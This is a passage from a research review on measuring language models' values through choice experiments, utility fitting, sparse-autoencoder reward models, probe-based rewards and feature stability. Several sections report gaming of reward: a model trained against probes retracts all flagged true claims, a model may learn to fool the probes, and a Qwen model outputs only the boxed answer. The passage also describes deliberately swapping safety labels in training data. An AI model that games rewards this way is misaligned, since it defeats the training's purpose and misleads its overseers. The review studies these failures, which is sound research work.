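| Weights used and the agents' true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
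| Weights reported and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights reported and weights used, for new agents with no assigned weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports hardly correlated with the new weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the fine-tuned models' success. To improve the reports, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for some agents and tested them on other agents. The last two rows are the most useful for describing existing values, because in those rows the models relied on their own assumptions about what somebody like Jean Valjean would want. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people's reports of their own weights.

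The study doesn't test whether models naturally add up features. An additive rule generated all the training choices, and the researchers didn't compare it with any other rule. They measured success by correlations between weights, not by the share of held-out choices that the weights predicted. They also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself that way.

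Freedman and Toni asked their models to name only the most important attribute, and 61% of the time the models named the one that contributed most to the fitted score. Many mismatches were close calls. But when the two disagreed, removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named. Fitted weights are therefore a better guide to these models' choices than the models' own explanations.

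### Moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine was an online experiment about a self-driving car that must kill one group of people or another. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), it collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people. The scenarios varied attributes such as age, sex, social status and the number of people in each group.

The usual summary is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is the probability of sparing the younger characters minus the probability of sparing the older ones, averaged over the scenarios' other features. Worldwide, the difference was 0.49.

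*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) calculated these nine effects for language models and measured how far each model's effects were from people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated this with 10,000 scenarios for standard models and 5,000 for models that reason before answering.

Researchers can calculate an average marginal component effect (AMCE) whether or not a model's values are additive, so having an AMCE for each feature doesn't show that they are. Suppose one model spares the young 40 percentage points more often than the old, whether or not everyone is crossing legally. Another spares them 80 points more often when everyone is crossing legally and shows no preference otherwise. If half the scenarios involve legal crossings, both models have an AMCE of 0.40, even though the second model's preference for the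 young depends on the law. The distance between two lists of AMCEs also doesn't measure how well either list predicts a particular choice. To measure that, researchers would have to fit a weighted sum to the choices in some dilemmas, use it to predict the choices in the rest, and compare its accuracy with that of a rule that allows interactions between features.

### Utilities without features

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, didn't break options into attributes. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each outcome x got an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers:

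P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 giving 50% and 1 giving about 84%. Larger models' choices fitted this formula better, and the largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples the researchers sampled. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results as models became more capable.

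In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They covered four subjects, including government policies and saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

This figure isn't comparable with Freedman and Toni's 80.4%. Attribute weights have to predict choices between options that the model has never compared, whereas these utilities predict choices within new pairs of outcomes whose utilities are already estimated. High accuracy here shows that a model ranks the outcomes consistently, but not that the ranking comes from a sum of features.

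*Utility Engineering* comes closer to weights when it calculates exchange rates. For N units of a good, such as lives saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues fit

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

If *a* is 1 for two countries and their *b* values differ by 2.3, ten lives in one are worth one life in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The reported rate for GPT-4o between the United States and Japan is roughly ten to one. The curve lets each extra life count for less, which an additive format can also do. But each outcome contains only one good, so the data can't show whether the value of saving lives in one country depends on what happens in another.

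### Wording, order and the option not to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether these exchange rates reflect anything GPT-4o values. They asked it to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it answered "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, it ranked the countries unequally. They also found that reordering the options in survey questions, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

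Other models also choose neutral options, as GPT-4o does. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that two values were equal or that it depended, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time when asked directly about their preferences. A neutral choice doesn't always reflect reluctance to answer. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models mostly chose to "decide randomly" between two patients who differed only in past unhealthy behaviour, but readily chose one when the patients differed in ways the models treated as legitimate grounds for choosing. Renaming the option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made little difference.

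Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on how they presented the questions. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and prompts with typing errors or long software logs. They also argue that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter when the options swap places. Averaging over both orders then gives each option 50%, the correct result for indifference.

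This deals with one kind of indifference, but a model could also break ties consistently. A model that always picks Japan when forced to choose gets a large gap in fitted utility, even if it would decline to choose if allowed, because the formula measures how reliably it picks one side. Rewording the question wouldn't reveal this if every version still forced a choice. But a model that favored Japan only to break ties would save ten lives elsewhere over one in Japan, so tie-breaking can't fully explain an exchange rate of ten to one.

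Later studies don't settle how serious the problem is. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared nine open-weight models' preferences about flights, restaurants and products, and found that the choice of model affected those preferences more than the wording did. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows every pair in both orders, and notes that people's moral judgements also shift with order and wording. It is still unclear whether models are more sensitive than people.

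Some shifts are also appropriate, unlike those caused by reversing the order of the answers. Reusens and colleagues found that models would pay more for a business traveller whose company covered the bill and less for a student on a budget, as a good travel agent would. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), all 12 models chose compromises and creative solutions less often when the prompt no longer mentioned feasibility and conflict resolution. On Dietrich and List's account, the prompt changed which features were salient, and the models may still weigh those features the same way.

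### Choices that no single ranking explains

Even with wording and order held fixed, some models' choices don't fit one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose which of two Moral Machine characters to sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

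They test whether random noise around a single ranking could explain such patterns. If a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. They found significant violations in every model. The test assumes equally noisy utilities, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary, so the violations count less strongly against *Utility Engineering*. If z's utility fluctuates much more than the others, their formula allows a model to pick x over y 98% of the time, y over z 51% and x over z only 64%. But the formula can't produce a full cycle like GPT-OSS's.

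Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on held-out pairs of items. The mixtures usually predicted choices between these pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with some of the largest gains on the moral dilemmas. It took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on those dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one, which favored protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals.

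Needing several rankings to describe a model's choices doesn't necessarily mean the model has several sets of values. Some models' answers about which of two atoms has the longer half-life also took more than one ranking to describe, probably because the models were confused. The researchers also can't rule out correlated errors. The results suggest that a single list of weights may describe some models well but be an average of conflicting lists for others.

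### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences measured in this way affect anything besides choices. They asked models to translate texts and to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other models, which were not told about the outcomes, then compared the results.

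Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model ranked highly over work done for one it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Telling models how important it was to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so models could improve their work and judges could detect the improvement. Models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the outcome.

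Mazeika and colleagues found a closer connection between fitted utilities and behaviour when the behaviour was a choice. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Weights fitted to choices may therefore predict what a model will pick or recommend, but not how hard it will work for that option.

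### Whether the attributes are the model's own

The experimenter chooses the attributes, and good predictions don't show that the model evaluates options in terms of those attributes. Suppose a model represents hotel rooms only by their comfort and prestige, and a harbour view adds 2 to comfort and 1 to prestige. The view is worth 5 points if the model's weights on comfort and prestige are 2 and 1, and also if they are 1 and 3, so the fitted weight on "harbour view" will be the same in both cases. If comfort and prestige are themselves weighted sums of the room's attributes, a weighted sum of those attributes will predict the model's choices perfectly, even though the model doesn't value any of the attributes for its own sake.

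Random assignment helps to rule out mistakes like the red-cup explanation of a preference for coffee, but it can't separate the effect of an attribute from the effect of what the model infers from it. A model may prefer the 26th floor because it expects less noise there, and it will expect less noise in every 26th-floor room unless the description gives it a reason not to. An experimenter could add that the hotel has a rooftop bar and see whether the preference reverses, but would first have to think of noise as a possible explanation.

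In a control experiment, Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging. This irrelevant attribute almost never contributed most to the fitted score. The result narrows the possibilities a little, because it shows that the models were responding to what the attributes meant, and not just to any row of the table marked "high".

Researchers can look inside the model instead of guessing its concepts in advance. Mazeika and colleagues trained a weighted sum of a model's internal activity to predict its utilities, and in larger models this did almost as well as fitting a separate utility to each outcome. The quantities in the sum come from the model itself, but they have no labels, so readers can't tell from the weights what the model values.

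## Reward models built on features found by interpretability

Sparse autoencoders may provide the labels that raw activity lacks. If their features match recognisable concepts, a reward model built on them could show which concepts raise or lower a score, and developers could change any weight they disagreed with.

### From internal activity to a weighted score

An ordinary reward model scores a reply by applying a list of weights u to the network's activity x, a list of numbers:

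r = u·x

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activity from features, each with a strength zᵢ and a direction dᵢ, which is the pattern of activity it adds. Apart from a constant, the rebuilt activity is z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ. Putting this into the formula gives

r ≈ z₁(u·d₁) + … + zₙ(u·dₙ)

The weight on each feature is therefore u·dᵢ. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and u is (3, −8.5). If "request met" has the direction (1, 0), its weight is 3. If "private data exposed" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), its weight is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 8.5 = −5. These are the assistant's weights, read off a reward model that has no separate component for either concept. The result is approximate, because an autoencoder never rebuilds the activity perfectly and the reward may depend on the part it misses.

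*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* closes this gap with a design called SARM, in which only the features reach the score. The researchers build it in four steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activity halfway through a Llama 3 language model as it reads about a billion tokens of web text.
2. They discard the model's later layers and keep only the autoencoder's encoder, the part that turns activity into feature strengths. They connect these strengths to a list of weights.
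3. They train the weights on about 80,000 comparisons between replies, using the standard formula for reward models.
4. GPT-4o reads texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it.

The score is then exactly w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. The version that uses a model with 3 billion parameters has 49,152 features, of which at most 144 are active for any one reply. A full explanation of why one reply scored higher than another could therefore involve up to 288 features.

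Step 3 also retrains the layers that feed the encoder, while the encoder stays fixed. The autoencoder therefore learned its features from activity that the model no longer produces, and a feature may now respond to different texts than it did then. GPT-4o labels the features after this training, so the labels describe the finished reward model.

### SARM's accuracy and its weights

The researchers tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores good replies above bad ones.

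| Reward model | Overall score | Safety | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, from half of an 8-billion-parameter model | 73.6 | 91.3 | 68.5 |
| The same, with a random layer in place of the encoder | 68.4 | 88.9 | 65.7 |
| Skywork, an ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters | 71.8 | 94.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 |

SARM had the highest overall score in the comparison, so readable weights don't have to make a reward model less accurate. It did worse than Skywork on safety and factuality but made up for this on other parts of the test. The smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2. The comparison with a random layer shows that training the autoencoder helped. But no comparison includes the same half-network with an ordinary reward head, so the results don't show how much the features raise or lower accuracy.

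Some of the weights look sensible, such as −0.00088 for a harmful advice feature and −0.00083 for a derogatory language feature. The labels fit less well with the texts that activate the features. The feature labelled "ethical considerations", with a weight of +0.00071, is active on a warning about requests for sensitive information, but also on a routine offer to answer further questions. A chatbot trained on this score might learn to end every reply with such an offer. The researchers didn't test this, because they only used SARM to judge existing replies.

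Features can also overlap. For example, one sentence praising reusable code activates both "calculations and programming" (+0.00080) and "general advice" (+0.00076). Training sets the two weights together, so their total may be right even though both features add to the sentence's score. But neither weight alone shows how much the sentence's merits count toward that score.

The researchers also tried multiplying a single feature's weight by a constant. They picked the feature most closely associated with safe replies in another dataset. The scores of good replies to safety questions rose clearly, while the scores of all other replies, taken together, hardly changed.

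Part of this result is guaranteed, because multiplying a weight w by c changes a score by (c − 1)·w·z, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive (z = 0). The experiment therefore tested where the feature is active. Scores for bad replies to safety questions may also have risen without this showing in the results, because the comparison group combined them with replies to every other kind of question. If so, the reward model would be no better at telling safe replies from unsafe ones.

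### Whether the directions need to be interpretable

Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small component on top. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each autoencoder feature was active on preferred replies and on rejected ones. It kept the 128 features most associated with preferred replies and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For each new reply, it measured how far the model's activity pointed in the direction of each of these 256 features and passed the results to a small neural network, which produced the score.

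The score is not strictly a weighted sum of features. The small network has a hidden layer, so the effect of one direction can depend on the others. Its inputs also differ from feature strengths, because activity can point partly in a feature's direction even when the autoencoder sets that feature to zero. A label based on the texts that activate a feature therefore doesn't fully describe the corresponding input.

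Liu and colleagues trained reward models on only about 1,000 comparisons per dataset. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, they tested several kinds of input and measured the percentage of comparisons each reward model got right.

| Input | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (attacks) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
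| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| All the activity at that layer | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, so most of the information about which reply people prefer is spread so widely through the model's activity that nearly any large set of directions will pick it up. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has found the concepts behind people's preferences.

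The reward model worked better with the selected directions than with all the activity when Liu and colleagues used it to filter a chatbot's training data. The chatbot wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. The researchers discarded pairs in which the reward model gave the supposedly correct answer a lower score, then trained the chatbot on the rest. On SafeRLHF, the chatbot trained using the selected directions favoured the safer reply in 79.9% of cases, compared with 78.7% using all the activity and 78.1% with no filtering. The selected directions also did better than all the activity on the other two tests, but by less than a point.

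Liu and colleagues think the selected directions carry over better from human-made examples to text the chatbot writes itself. They found that the two kinds of text looked more alike along those directions than in the activity as a whole. They may be right, but they didn't train a chatbot with the random directions, so using fewer numbers could explain the small improvement just as well as using meaningful ones.

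### Testing safety features through the training data

If a feature reflects what a reward model has learned about safety, it should help identify the training examples the model learned this from. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested features this way in two reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons about safety.

They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's activity. For each feature they compared its total strength on preferred replies, h⁺, with its total strength on rejected replies, h⁻:

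s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got a 5. On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

GPT-4o labeled the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the feature's score is +0.59, which means it is more active on the preferred, safer replies. It may respond to the subject of harm, which a refusal also mentions. Someone who read only the label would probably give this feature a weight with the wrong sign.

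Shi and colleagues next gave every comparison a safety score. They added up the strengths of the features with positive s, subtracted those of the features with negative s, divided by the length of the reply, and took the difference between the preferred and rejected replies. This is a weighted sum in which every weight is +1 or −1. They then swapped the labels on the comparisons with the highest scores, so that the worse reply counted as the better one, and trained new reward models on the altered data. These are the results for the smaller model, which scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on ordinary chat before any tampering:

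| How they chose the comparisons to swap | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap between the replies' rewards | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping about 500 comparisons lowered the safety score by nine points, while swapping even 5% of the comparisons didn't harm chat performance. The features therefore identified the examples from which a model learns safety in particular. They also helped clean the data. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised the smaller model's safety score to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing more didn't help further.

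These results depended on adapting the autoencoder to safety data. With an autoencoder trained only on general text, swapping 0.5% of the comparisons lowered the safety score by just over a point. Shi and colleagues also didn't test their method against asking a language model to pick the comparisons most relevant to safety, which might have found many of the same ones. Their experiment shows that the features are useful for sorting training data, but it doesn't measure how much weight the reward model puts on any of them.

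### Rewarding a model for correcting its own claims

The studies described so far built or examined judges of text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) went further and used a model's internal activity as the reward for training it. They wanted Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to hallucinate less, that is, to present fewer false claims as fact.

Checking facts takes a lot of work, because someone has to find each claim in an answer, search for evidence and decide whether a proposed correction is right. But a model's internal activity often contains information about whether a claim is true, even if it can't be obtained by asking the model. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained small classifiers called probes to read this information.

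Gemma first wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted nearly 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web searches. It found support for 65% of the claims and marked 23% as unsupported, which the study counts as hallucinations. The remaining 12% had too little evidence or conflicting verdicts. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the results.

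Using these labels, the researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activity:

- One finds where each claim begins and ends.
- One estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination.
- One estimates the probability that a correction succeeds, which means that it identifies the error and replaces it with something true.
- One estimates the probability that a retraction succeeds, which means that it withdraws the right part of the claim.

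The last three probes give each word in a passage a share of attention, average the activity according to those shares, and apply weights to the average. This would be a weighted sum of the activity if the shares were fixed, but they depend on the activity, so these probes can respond to combinations that a weighted sum would miss. None of the probes adds up a list of named features.

During training, Gemma writes an answer, and the first two probes flag any claim with at least a 70% estimated chance of being false. In a separate conversation, Gemma must keep, correct or retract the flagged claim. It makes 32 attempts per claim, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely.

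| What Gemma does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes something illegible or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Keeps the claim, or comments on it too vaguely | 0 |
| Retracts the claim | 0.65 × (probability that the retraction succeeds − λ) |
| Corrects the claim | Probability that the correction succeeds |

The original version of Gemma judges whether a reply is legible and specific, and the probes supply the probabilities. The researchers limit both the quantity in brackets and the reward for a correction to between 0.1 and 0.95. They cap the reward at 0.65 if the correction isn't specific enough.

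The designers gave retractions a weight of 0.65 because retracting is easier than correcting. If λ is 0 and a retraction has an 80% chance of success, it earns 0.52 on average, so Gemma should correct the claim only if it has more than a 52% chance of getting the correction right. λ rises when more than 40% of Gemma's repairs are retractions and falls when fewer are, which pushes Gemma towards a fixed mix of the two.

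### How much the training helped

After 360 training steps, the researchers tested Gemma on 999 new questions. They let it insert its corrections and retractions into the answer as it wrote, and had Gemini check the results. For each repair, Gemma produced 32 candidates. It took the action that most of them used, then the candidate with the highest probe score. The averages over three training runs were as follows.

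| | Unresolved hallucinations per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without inserted repairs | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after subtracting the hallucinations it repaired | 7.4 | 58% |

The last row also adds the true claims that Gemma wrongly withdrew. The largest improvement, 35 percentage points, was indirect. Once an answer contained a few corrections, Gemma made fewer false claims in the rest of it.

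Much of the reduction in hallucinations doesn't require any training. Hallucinations fell by 31% when the probes flagged claims and the original model inserted its own repairs. They fell by 39% after ordinary fine-tuning on the graded repairs, though the researchers tried this only once. Training on the probes' rewards reduced them by about 57% with one candidate per repair and 58% with 32. The rewards therefore account for a little under half of the 58% reduction, and the system still needs the probes to flag claims when people use it.

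The researchers looked for side effects and found few. When it didn't insert repairs, the trained model made as many claims per answer as the original model, so it hadn't become vague. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's in 50.9% of comparisons, and the trained model's results on most standard tests hardly changed.

Using the probes to choose repairs also worked better than using Gemma's own ratings. When the original model wrote 256 candidate repairs for each flagged claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved about 34% of the hallucinations, while choosing by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10 resolved about 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings made it hallucinate more. This supports the idea that a model's internal activity can contain useful information that its answers don't.

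Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe rewards cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps, compared with at least $344,000 for having Gemini check every repair. The estimate leaves out the cost of the labels needed to train the probes, including Gemini's grades for more than 600,000 repairs.

### Satisfying the probe instead of the goal

A probe is only a proxy for the truth, so training against it could teach a model to raise the probe's score without correcting anything. For example, the model could change its internal activity so that the probe scored false corrections as true. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can then affect its reward only through what it writes. A further penalty discourages it from writing very differently from the original model.

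The model being trained could still learn to write false corrections that mislead the frozen copy. If it had done so on a large scale, the probes' scores would have risen without Gemini's grades improving. But the share of flagged hallucinations that Gemini graded as resolved rose from 17% before training to just over half at the end, with a dip partway through. The table shows averages over three runs, with one candidate per repair and no repairs inserted into the answers.

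| Training step | Hallucinations corrected | Hallucinations retracted | True claims kept after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

The first two columns of results are percentages of the hallucinations that the probes caught. Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, and by step 60 the model was retracting half of these claims but correcting almost none. It got better at correcting later, probably because the changing value of λ made retractions less rewarding.

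The last column shows a failure unrelated to fooling a probe. About 15% of the flagged claims were true. The original model kept 37% of these, but the trained model kept none, because keeping a claim always earns 0, while any clear and specific correction earns at least 0.1, however badly the probe scores it. The researchers had trained the reward probes only on repairs to unsupported claims, so the reward could not reflect that a flagged claim was true.

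In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, the list of features left out "keeps a true claim", and training drove that feature to its minimum. The damage was limited because false alarms were rare. With inserted repairs, the model withdrew about 0.9 true claims per answer and resolved about 3.1 false ones. If the probes had been less accurate, or the model more accurate to begin with, it could have withdrawn many more true claims for each false one it resolved.

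Inserted repairs also derailed about 3% of answers. In an answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a real mistake about a raid. It later wrote that it didn't know of any such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it said.

The evidence suggests that this amount of training taught the model to repair claims more than to exploit the probes. But Gemini graded the final answers using the same instructions and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so a model that learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would appear to have improved. The researchers checked more than 500 labels by hand to reduce this risk. Training was also short, and Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

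### What changes inside the trained model

In all these experiments, the weights or probes are part of a judge. A chatbot can learn to write text that the judge scores highly without acquiring the judge's weights or any representation of what the judge measures. Even Gemma's 10% improvement without inserted repairs shows only that its writing changed, not that it values truth. To see what training does to the model itself, researchers have to examine its internals before and after training.

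Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as it learned to solve mathematics problems. Separate autoencoders for each saved stage of training would have produced different lists of features, so the researchers trained one autoencoder on activity from all 13 stages and kept it fixed. This let them follow the same 12,288 features throughout training.

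Most features hardly changed. The ones that rose most closely with the reward were active on paragraph breaks, new lines, headings and the start of each step. One paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. Features that represented the objects and units in the problems became weaker.

The reward partly explains this, because an answer earned it only if it was correct and appeared inside a required marker. The researchers therefore measured correctness and format separately. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activity to see whether this would have the same effect as training.

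| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of training, and in both cases most of the gain came from formatting answers correctly. Longer training also improved the model's mathematics. After 2,000 more steps, 40.8% of answers were correct, up from 30.0% for the original model on the same measure, and nearly all were in the required format.

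Du and colleagues found that a set of features connected with arithmetic mattered more for getting answers right than the features that rose with the reward. Removing the arithmetic features from the trained model reduced its accuracy on a set of school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

One heavily trained version also learned to earn the reward by giving only the answer in the required marker, which cut its responses on training problems from 205 tokens to 9. It still wrote out full solutions to problems from other sources.

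Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, ran into a similar problem when they looked for features of good reasoning. They sorted pieces of a model's reasoning by whether they had earned a high or a low reward, then trained an autoencoder on them. Its features separated the two groups with a score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation, while an autoencoder that had never seen the rewards scored 0.01. But most of the difference came from whether the text looked like a finished solution.

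A feature can rise with reward without being something the model values. Qwen's features for paragraph breaks rise with reward, probably because solutions laid out in steps tended to earn the reward, so the model starts new paragraphs more often. A feature's strength shows how much the model uses it, which could be as a means, as a habit or as part of the text it is writing. To show that the model values the feature, researchers would have to change it while holding its usual consequences fixed, and see whether the model's choices change.

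## Whether features found by interpretability are stable enough to carry values

An experimenter testing whether a model values a feature must be able to find the same feature each time, and so must a developer who gives the feature a weight. If the assistant's weight of −5 applies to one feature of a sparse autoencoder, it protects privacy only while that feature is active on every exposure of private data and on little else. Researchers have tested whether features are this reliable by training an autoencoder twice, changing the number of features, measuring what the features leave out, and changing the model or its input text.

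### Training the same autoencoder twice

An autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

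They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using the directions that determine when a feature is active and once using the directions it adds to the rebuilt activity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

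Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them were missing from all the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in another run was only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature comes back. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an early language model, and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. They also compared several kinds of autoencoder:

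| Kind of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation in activity explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (penalises total strength) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trains for several limits at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
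| TopK (keeps only the strongest features) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the kinds that explained more of the activity were less reproducible. More training helps, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and broader meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The features still got convincing labels, but very few of them reappeared in other runs. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

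Studies from late 2026 confirm that reproducibility depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) varied how many features could be active at once, training three TopK autoencoders at each setting on a smaller Pythia model. With 64 active features, 64% of all features appeared in all three runs. This fell to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256, partly because most features were then almost never active. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can therefore identify many of the unreliable features without training a second autoencoder.

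*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data for autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and compared each one with an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. About 2% of features matched closely after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet even the autoencoder trained on the least data reconstructed the model's activity almost as well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

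Seed dependence is a smaller problem for specifying values than for describing them. Developers who specify values can keep one autoencoder fixed, so each weight always applies to the same calculation. But an auditor who trains two autoencoders on the same reward model with different random seeds may get two different lists of weights, and have no reason to treat either as the correct description of what the model rewards.

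### How finely to divide the features

Developers must also choose how many features an autoencoder has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any number gives a complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger ones to smaller ones. If an added feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder had been missing information, and if it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller one already represented that information in another way.

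Of the 1,536 features in the larger autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768 features. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Other features in the larger autoencoder were finer versions or combinations of features in the smaller one.

Leask and colleagues took the combinations apart by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Using the parts, a language model could pick the matching feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the decomposition is far from exact.

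Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why larger autoencoders combine features. With three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder can have six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the same square with only one. Training favours the nine-feature solution because it rewards having few active features.

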